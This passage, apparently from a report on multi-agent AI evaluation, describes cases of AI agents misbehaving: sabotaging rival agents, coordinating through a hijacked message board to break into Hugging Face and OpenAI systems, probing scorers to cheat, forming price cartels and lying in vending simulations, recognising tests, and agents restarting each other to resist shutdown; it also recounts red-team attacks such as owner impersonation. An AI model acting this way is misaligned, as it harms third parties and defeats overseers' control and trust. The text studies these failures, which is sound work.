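### Incompatible instructions

After seeing something similar in real use, Anthropic also tested agents whose users, unlike those in these teams, wanted different results. Three copies of a model had instructions to rewrite the same program, each into a different new programming language, and none was told about the others. Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run.

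With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. In 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the conflict never ended. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

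More capable models were not always gentler. Agents running Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. In some runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers conceded. This was peaceful, but two agents abandoned their users' requests under a rule that no user had approved. In many of the other truces, the agents apologized, cleaned up and asked a person to decide, which seems better.

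Conflicts like this would matter less if people could always step in and stop the agents. An agent that lets its operators correct it or shut it down is called corrigible. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown formally that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose two agents each shut down when told to, but each restarts the other if it goes offline, as backup systems commonly do. An operator who shuts them down one at a time will never have both offline at once.

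### Team habits in tasks meant for one agent

The shift can also happen in the opposite direction, when a model trained in teams gets a task it is supposed to do alone. Developers have good reason to train models in teams, because agents that work in parallel finish sooner and can handle more material. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would therefore replace hand-written team roles with training. OpenAI now trains its leading models to delegate work to a small number of subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool.

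In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an agent can exploit flaws in software. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they turned a shared service for installing software into a message board. They also got access to the internet. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and into OpenAI's own research computers.

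METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned a test with $N=1$, but the agents themselves raised $N$ to about 1,200.

The agents soon divided up the work. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some recipients passed parts of theirs on to others. Agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on their own task but would teach the group something. Most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so much of this effort did nothing to help them cheat.

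Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR found that they joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

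#### Whether team training was the cause

OpenAI believes that this behavior began as a generalization from training with the collaboration tool, where models learned that cooperating with other agents helps. They then applied this lesson when they had separate tasks and no such tool. OpenAI says the message board was outside the models' usual training conditions. The agents' willingness to take orders from strangers is consistent with this explanation, because in a real team, a message from another agent usually comes from a colleague with the same goal, and obeying it is usually right.

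But nobody has tested the explanation by training a similar model without the collaboration tool. After the incident, OpenAI arrived at it by searching old training records for such behavior. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so it provides no independent check.

The records also suggest a more direct cause. In rare cases during training, agents without the collaboration tool found improvised ways to communicate, and training then reinforced this behavior. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The model that led the attack had trained while an earlier message board existed. To that extent, the agents were repeating something that had worked in tasks meant for one agent, rather than carrying over a habit from teams.

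Agents may also have had enough reason to cooperate without any team training. The first note on the earlier board, in May, came from an agent that needed a missing file and guessed that another agent might have it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them. A persistent agent that has been rewarded for such behavior might seek help from any available source when it gets stuck.

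Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. When the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. But these agents were a small and unusual minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, so their behavior is not a good guide to how such a group would influence a typical agent.

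In a similar case involving another company's model, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests. Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way but has no confirmation, so the case does not settle whether team training explains the behavior. Anderson would find that explanation less worrying than the alternative, which is that agents learn to recruit each other as a general strategy for getting what they want. A developer could change how it trains subagents, but almost any demanding training might teach the general strategy.

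The test conditions also contributed, because OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later evaluation, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often OpenAI's products would do the same, though it does show what the underlying models can do.

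### Training against hostile agents

OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Anthropic saw problems after similar training, which taught Claude models business skills and how to resist adversarial agents. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which models run competing vending machine businesses, some of these models lied, formed price cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed the training and left it out of Opus 4.8.

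Anderson writes that the behaviors then disappeared, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a smaller change. Andon Labs found none of the earlier models' deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but it still joined price cartels, though less than they had. It also ran the business much worse than previous Opus and Sonnet models.

This is the closest thing to a test of whether competitive training carries over to other interactions between agents, and the result suggests that it does. But Opus 4.8 also differs from its predecessors in other ways, and a model that is worse at running a business might form fewer cartels for that reason alone.

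Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5, which was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. NeuronFeed reports that in a separate business simulation, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. We can't tell whether Fable 5 supports or undermines the explanation without knowing whether Anthropic had put the old training back.

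Models trained by other companies than Anthropic also form cartels. When Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year, all three coordinated prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 earned the most, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented rival bids from suppliers, broke truces and ignored refund requests. A simulation that scores models only on money rewards this behavior, so leaving out one part of a model's training may reduce cartels without removing the incentive to form them.

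## Tests with held-out partners and searches for worst cases

Before release, a developer can test an agent with partners it never trained with. The joint policy correlation matrix is one such test, but its partners all come from the same training method. A broader test requires designing partners that behave differently.

### The Melting Pot protocol

The best-known collection of such partners is DeepMind's Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. A test has four steps:

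1. The developers receive a game, including its map, objects and physical rules. They train a group of agents in it by any method they like.
2. The evaluators put some of these agents, called the focal agents, back into the same game. Background agents, which the focal agents have never met, take the remaining places. A game with a particular set of background agents is a scenario.
3. Everyone plays, and the focal agents' networks stay frozen.
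4. The score is the focal agents' average reward. Evaluators usually rescale it so that 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of an "exploiter", an agent that trained on that very scenario.

In one of the games, 16 players plant and eat berries. Berries of a given color ripen faster the more common that color is, and each player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favorite color and 1 for any other. One scenario puts four focal agents that prefer red among twelve background agents that plant green. The focal agents do best if they notice this convention and follow it. The number of players and the map are the same as in training, so in the notation of the deployment gap, only $\mu$ has changed.

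Focal agents are the minority in some scenarios and the majority in others. A third type of scenario fills every place with copies of a single focal agent to test what would happen if every agent behaved like it.

To make a background agent, the designers choose a behavior, such as cleaning a shared river only when others clean it too. They then train agents with rewards for that behavior and reject any that fail to show it. This takes much less work than designing a new game, so the first release had about 85 scenarios for 21 games.

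Some agents did well in training and badly in the scenarios. In two games, agents trained to maximize the group's reward scored about as well as selfish agents in training, but their scores were closer to those of random play when they played with background agents. They had trained only with cooperators, and the background agents exploited them. In the river-cleaning game, however, only the agents trained on the group's reward clearly beat random play. In a chemistry game, one method did well until every player was a copy of the same agent, because some of its agents had learned specialized jobs that depended on others doing the rest.

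*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. The algorithm that had ranked last of three now ranked first. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they added a component that rescales rewards during training, so the ranking partly reflects engineering details.

The rescaled scores can also be misleading. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks.

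#### Replacing part of the group during training

Later work replaces group members during training. *Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) randomly swaps some agents for stand-ins that alternate between imitating the group's past behavior and moving away from it. Feng and colleagues compared this method with five others on 25 Melting Pot scenarios, and it had the best score in 22. However, they rescaled the scores to give the best method in each scenario a 1, so a score of 1 does not mean that the agents played well.

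Two of the other methods train agents with saved earlier versions of the group, which should add variety. In three of the five games, both did worse on average than ordinary training. Feng and colleagues argue that old versions cover only habits the group has already had. Scores also varied widely within a game. One method's scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.86 across five scenarios of a coordination game, so its average would be a poor guide to its score with any particular set of partners.

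### Unit tests for cooperation

Software engineers measure how often a program works on typical inputs, but they also write unit tests, which check that it gives the right output in specific awkward cases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to agents that cook with a partner in Overcooked. Each test puts the agent in a situation where any person could say what it should do, and checks whether the agent does so within a time limit.

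- State tests have the same right answer whoever the partner is. For example, the agent needs an onion and there is one on the counter.
- Partner tests depend on what the partner is doing. If the partner is carrying a soup and insists on getting past, the agent should move aside.
- Memory tests require the agent to have watched its partner for a while. If the partner has stopped moving, perhaps because the player has left the keyboard, the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

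Each situation has several slightly different versions, for example with different starting positions for the agent, because a learned agent may pass one version and fail another. The agent plays each test 50 times.

None of the reinforcement-learning agents scored above 65% on the suite. The researchers' hand-coded planner scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

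Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average reward with 20 models of human players that it had not trained with. This measure and the unit tests often gave different results. When training episodes began from situations in recorded games between people, agents did better on the unit tests but their average reward stayed the same or fell, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have dropped this method.

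It is less clear that such a developer would have been wrong. The unit tests don't account for how often each situation comes up, so an agent could improve on rare situations while getting worse on common ones. Knott and colleagues also left out situations with more than one reasonable action, which probably include many of the hard ones in cooperation. They do not treat a perfect score as proof of robustness.

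### Separating new partners from new environments

Melting Pot changes the partners and keeps the environment the same. A full test would cover all four combinations of familiar or new partners with familiar or new environments, as in the foraging game from the follow-up to Jha and colleagues' work. The following invented success rates for three kitchen robots show why all four matter.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
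|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar partners, familiar kitchens | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| Familiar partners, new kitchens | 85% | 50% | 80% |
| New partners, new kitchens | 45% | 45% | 20% |
| Average | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

The robots have the same average but need different changes to their training. Robot A loses 40 points when its partners change and 5 when the kitchen changes, so it needs more varied partners in training, while Robot B needs more varied kitchens.

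Robot C does well with a new partner or a new kitchen, but usually fails when both are new. If the losses from the two changes added up, it would still succeed 70% of the time. Its actual success rate is 50 points lower because the changes interact. Perhaps it copes with a new kitchen by following a partner it knows, and with a new partner by relying on a kitchen it knows.

A Melting Pot-style test would fill in only the second row. Robot A would fail and the other two would pass, although Robot C does worst of all when everything is new.

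This approach requires a larger test. Estimating the effect of the combination means adding and subtracting all four success rates, which doubles the standard error. With 100 independent trials per combination, each rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and the combined effect has one of up to 10. A test of this size can detect a 50-point effect but not a 10-point one.

### Best responses and exploitability

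Held-out tests sample partners that someone thought of. An alternative is to search for the partner or opponent that makes the agent do worst. Given the policies $\pi_{-i}$ of all the others, agent $i$'s best responses are the policies with the highest expected return:

$$\text{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})=\arg\max_{\pi_i}J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent of a perfect player can still expect some score $v$, called the value of the game. The exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is how much more than $v$ a best response to it earns:

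$$\text{Expl}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{opp}}(\pi',\pi)-v.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, $v=0$. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, so the exploitability is 0.25. Against opponents who choose uniformly at random, the same player breaks even on average, as a perfect player would, so testing against any number of them would not reveal the weakness.

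Nobody can compute a best response exactly in a game as large as Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Researchers instead train an opponent to beat one particular agent. The opponent's winnings give a lower bound on that agent's exploitability. A failed attack proves little, because a better attacker might succeed.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents, which they called adversarial policies, against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the robots were below human level, so they might have been vulnerable just because they played poorly.

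Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In games, the adversary could only make legal moves. During training, it could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not see the network's weights.

The training differed from self-play in three ways. KataGo was frozen, and the adversary learned only from its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

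The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a rematch.

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an adversary with a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

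This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Yet it loses to amateurs, because it plays ordinary Go badly. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

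#### Attempted defenses

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each. In the second defense, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness.

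| Defense | New attack | KataGo-style program's search steps per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Getting the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same with more positions (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

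The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Still, the programs seemed to learn each variant of the ring separately, while people can easily deal with them all once they know the idea.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to learn how such rings are captured. This is the same problem as a private convention in a cooperative game, except that the two copies share a mistake.

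In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Because defending against a known attack takes relatively little computation, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, especially if researchers find more efficient ways to generate them. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while others attack it.

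*ResTNet* (2024) reports that adding transformer layers to the usual kind of network significantly reduced the success rate of an existing ring attack from 70%. However, resisting an existing attack is easier than resisting a new one. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

### Why adversaries refuse to help in cooperative tasks

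An opponent that minimizes KataGo's score in Go is just trying to win, but a partner that minimizes the shared score in a cooperative task will refuse to cooperate. Knott and colleagues rejected adversarial search for this reason. In Overcooked, an adversary could stand at the delivery point for the whole game, which would give every agent a score of zero and reveal no weakness.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, solve this by allowing only adversaries that would be good partners for somebody. If $O_i$ is the adversary's goal, such as a low score for the agent under test, the adversary solves

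$$\max_{\pi_i}O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi_i\in\text{BR}_i(\pi'_{-i})\ \text{for some}\ \pi'_{-i}.$$

On the narrow road, suppose the learned agent can steer right or left, while the adversary can also park across the road. An unrestricted adversary would park, but the constraint rules this out because parking always scores 0, while the better side scores at least 0.5 with any partner. Keeping left is allowed because it is the best response to a driver who keeps left. An adversary facing an agent that keeps right will therefore keep left, which exposes a real weakness. If the agent can learn too, it ends up choosing a side by coin toss, as the minimax policy did.

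To enforce the constraint, rational policy gradient gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to score well with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its behavior so that whatever the adversary learns from it will work badly with the agent under test, by calculating how a change in its behavior would alter the adversary's next learning step. When driving, for example, the manipulator would keep left, and the adversary would learn to do the same. The manipulator is needed only during training.

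Lauffer and colleagues used the method on an Overcooked agent that scored 240, or 12 soups, with a copy of itself. With the adversary it scored 4.6, less than a quarter of a soup per game. The agent had learned to play with both cooks moving around each other clockwise. The adversary went counterclockwise, which works just as well if both cooks do it.

#### How the result depends on the attack

The method can search for a partner with whom the agent scores badly, or for one with whom the agent has high regret, meaning that another agent would score much better with the same partner. Lauffer and colleagues tried both searches in a game where two players collect colored coins and score up to 1 point for matching colors.

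| How the agent had trained | Score in training | With a score-minimizing partner | With a regret-maximizing partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against rational score-minimizers | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against rational regret-maximizers | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The score-minimizing search missed a weakness in the self-play agent, so a developer who ran only that search would have picked the most fragile of the three agents as the most robust. Without the rationality constraint, every agent scored zero because the adversary collected no coins.

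In theory, the constraint can still allow sabotage. If some partner can ruin the task alone, for example by blocking the delivery point, the adversary's actions make no difference with that partner, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to it. The method probably avoids this in practice because an adversary whose score is always zero has nothing to learn from. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their training always produces rational partners, and the manipulators make training several times slower.

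A search limited to rational adversaries also leaves out many real people, such as beginners and players who have walked away from the keyboard. They are poor partners for almost anyone, but agents still have to work with them. In Strouse and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit of a varied pool of training partners came from practice with bad players. Unit tests with a partner who stands still therefore remain useful alongside the search.

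### Searching for hard environments

Developers can search over environments in a similar way, and the same problem arises. A search for the kitchen where agents score lowest would find one with no route to the pot. PAIRED, a method from 2020 that Lauffer and colleagues adapted for partners, avoids this by maximizing regret. One program designs environments, and two agents learn in them. The designer's reward is the regret, measured as the second agent's score minus the first agent's.

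The designer's reward is the second agent's score minus the first agent's. In a kitchen with no route to the pot, both agents score 0, so the designer gets 0. If the second agent scores 200 in an awkward kitchen and the first scores 20, the designer gets 180. The designer therefore favors kitchens that are possible but that the first agent has not mastered. This depends on the second agent being good enough, because a kitchen where both agents fail looks impossible even if a person could manage it.

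Training an attacker can take a lot of computation. The ring attack on KataGo took the equivalent of over 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation and doesn't train an attacker. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of situations and looks for the most damaging one of each kind. This helps a developer find many different weaknesses, whereas training does little to push an attacker towards a second trick once the first one works.

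The thesis also covers MAESTRO, which trains agents for two-player games by choosing environments and opponents together. This could matter for a robot like the invented Robot C, because a search over partners in familiar kitchens, or over kitchens with familiar partners, might find nothing worse than its 80% success rate. Only a search over both would find the combinations where it succeeds 20% of the time.

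### From a passed test to a decision to deploy

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single loss proves that KataGo can lose to the ring trick, while a thousand wins do not rule out such a trick. There are three main objections to treating a passed test as proof that a system is safe to deploy.

#### Someone chose the held-out partners

Melting Pot's designers chose the background agents' habits and trained those agents with methods similar to the ones under test. An agent can therefore pass every scenario and still fail with a kind of partner the designers did not think of. Anyone can also download the background agents, which are no longer held out once someone trains with them.

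Evaluators have to choose some set of partners, though, and testing with a poor sample of unfamiliar partners is still better than testing with none. They can also add to a test suite over time. Melting Pot's second release had more than three times as many scenarios as its first, and Knott and colleagues watched trained agents play to find new cases to test. Outside evaluators could keep some partners secret. These measures work well for kinds of partners that someone has already met or imagined, but they can't show how many other kinds there are.

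#### An average hides rare failures

An agent that completes 1,000 independent encounters without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would have a clean record about 5% of the time. In a fleet with 100,000 encounters a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures daily. If the 1,000 encounters involved only 20 different partners, the agent could still be unable to work with as many as 14% of all partners.

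A rare failure can stay hidden for a long time. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring trick before their adversary found it.

Besides reporting the mean, developers can report the worst scenario, write unit tests for dangerous cases, and train adversaries. These methods find failures that random encounters would rarely produce, but they don't give a failure rate. A developer who finds and fixes ten failures this way still doesn't know how often the system will fail in use.

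#### A worst case may be rare or common

The ring adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, but that figure doesn't show how often KataGo loses overall. Almost nobody played the way the adversary did, and KataGo remained an excellent practice partner. A developer who delayed every release until no adversary could win might never release anything, and might spend the whole safety budget on situations that never occur.

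This objection is weaker when someone gains from the failure. After Wang and colleagues published the attack, other people used it to beat several top Go programs. The rate of such games before publication would not have predicted this. The counterparts of a trading or negotiating agent have far more to gain than a Go player does, and they can practice against a copy of the agent if they can get one. For such systems, the effort needed to find an attack is a better guide to risk than how often attacks have happened so far.

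In cooperative work, usually nobody is trying to cause a failure, so how often a failure would occur matters more. But the worst case can still be common. The partner that cut the Overcooked agent's score from 240 to 4.6 only walked around the kitchen in the other direction, and half of all people might do the same. A search for the worst partner doesn't measure how common that partner's behavior is, so a developer would have to watch real people play to find out.

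## Predicting a large deployment from small trials

A company that plans to release 100,000 shopping agents can test one thoroughly, but it can't run all 100,000 in advance with the real sellers, customers and rival agents they will meet. In the notation of the deployment gap, it wants to estimate $J(\pi;N',\mu',m')$ before the deployment conditions $N'$, $\mu'$ and $m'$ exist. It can simulate the deployment, extrapolate from tests of one agent or a small group, or release the system to some users first. The accuracy of a simulation depends on how realistic its participants are. Extrapolation assumes that no new effects appear with more agents, and a limited release assumes that the early users' results don't depend on everyone else's.

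### A simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market in which LLM agents act for both the customers and the restaurants. Each customer's agent looks for certain dishes at a Mexican restaurant with certain amenities, such as outdoor seating. It can search, exchange messages with the restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice its average price to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. The score, consumer welfare, is the total value of all orders minus what the customers paid.

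When agents could choose from the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Results were worse with ordinary text search. Bansal and colleagues also report that performance "degrades sharply with scale", by which they mean the number of search results, not the number of agents. They kept the market at 100 customers and 300 restaurants and raised the number of results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however long the list was.

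This result is relevant to growth because a bigger market would probably produce longer lists, but it provides no evidence about what happens when thousands of agents compete for the same tables.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that sellers might respond by competing on speed instead of price or quality. The simulated sellers could not do this because the market was static and nobody learned from past sales. The simulation revealed a weakness that real sellers could exploit, but it could not show how the market would change once they did.

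### Whether simulated people resemble real ones

Many tests of agents also need a human user, and developers usually have an LLM play that part. In τ-bench, for example, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

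The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once. When something went wrong, they politely tried another approach, while people were more likely to complain.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt describing how people behave. It made some of the simulated customers' habits more human, but their overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. The figure for humans is imperfect too, because the participants were crowdworkers playing a role and had no real flights to change.

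Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated customers underestimate agents' success rates on hard tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones. Success rates also varied by up to 9 points depending on which LLM played the customer. The simulated customers were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A developer therefore can't correct for the simulation by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the right correction would depend on the tasks and on who the customers are.

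A simulation might rank agents correctly even if it scores them all too high. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether three sets of existing checks would detect a simulated user that favors one agent. All three missed it, although the bias changed the agents' scores and ranks. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

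A developer can often run the same models that other companies' agents use, which makes those agents easier to simulate. But their instructions, tools and memories are usually secret, and these can affect the agents' behavior as much as the model does.

### Models that recognize a test

A realistic simulation can still mislead if the agent recognizes the test and changes its behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its alignment results, and cautions that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

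Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. Anthropic had the same problem with an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and withheld full results from one set of tests in the system card because the model had so often recognized the tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

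A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. To find out whether recognition affected Claude Mythos Preview's behavior, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represents test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the results, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse, but that deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests that some behaviors are more common than ordinary tests indicate. Suppressing internal activity can have side effects, so the size of the increase can't be used to reliably correct ordinary test results.

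The error could also go the other way, because an agent that thinks a market is a game might be more ruthless than it would be with real money.

### Two weeks with live agents

A live test uses real people and working systems, but usually only a few agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

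One attack exploited how agents identify their owner. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel the agent already used, the agent detected the different user ID and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and deleted its own memory files on request. Several researchers had tried impersonation without success before one found this method, so a shorter test could easily have missed it.

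Other failures involved several agents. When a researcher told two of them to reply to each other's messages, the agents did so for at least nine days and designed their own coordination protocol. In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" stored in a document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a holiday on which the agent was supposed to make other agents shut down, and the agent tried to do this. It also shared the document with another agent without being told to.

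Some interactions made the agents safer. One agent warned another that a researcher's request looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a common safety policy.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur and did not estimate how often. With six agents, they also could not measure how far a harmful document would spread. If each agent that adopts the document passes it to 0.8 others on average, it reaches about five agents in total and then stops spreading. If each passes it to 1.5 others, ten rounds of sharing reach about 170 agents in a large population, and the number keeps growing. In a group of six, the two cases would look much the same.

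### Extrapolation from a model of one agent

A developer can also measure groups of several sizes and extend the curve, as the Ringelmann law does for teams of LLM agents. This fails if something new happens beyond the largest size tested, such as a group passing the critical size at which it stops agreeing. Itkin starts from the individual agent instead and builds a surrogate, a cheap formula that stands in for the LLM:

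1. Work out what each agent observes: a signal that everyone shares, one shared within a group, or only its neighbors' behavior.
2. Check that the outcome of interest depends on the agents' behavior at all.
3. Ask the LLM for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions in different situations, and fit a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to them.
4. Simulate as many copies of the formula as needed.

Itkin applied this to EconAgent, an existing simulation in which LLM households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Collecting 6,000 decisions from DeepSeek cost 67 cents.

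The second step ruled out one of EconAgent's best-known results. Its developers had reported a correlation of −0.918 between unemployment and economic growth, which also move in opposite directions in real economies. When Itkin had the households decide whether to work by tossing a coin, the correlation was −0.998. The simulation calculates output almost entirely from the number of people at work, so the result is not evidence of how LLMs behave.

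#### Why the error falls, and when it stops

Suppose all agents see the same signal $g$, such as the inflation rate. Agent $i$ responds with $f(g)+\xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is independent random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average response is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\big[f(g)+\xi_i\big]=f(g)+\frac1N\sum_i\xi_i.$$

The surrogate predicts $f(g)$, so its only error is the average of the random terms, which is typically about $\sigma/\sqrt N$. This holds even if $f$ is strongly curved, because every agent responds to the same $g$.

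Now suppose each agent misreads the signal independently, with an average error of zero and a variance of $\tau^2$. The average response then settles near $f(g)+b$, where

$$b=\tfrac12 f''(g)\,\tau^2.$$

This bias comes from the curve of $f$ and does not shrink as agents are added. The random part of the error is about $|f'(g)|\,\tau/\sqrt N$, which does shrink. The two are equal at

$$N^*=\frac{f'(g)^2\,\tau^2}{b^2}=\frac{4f'(g)^2}{f''(g)^2\,\tau^2}.$$

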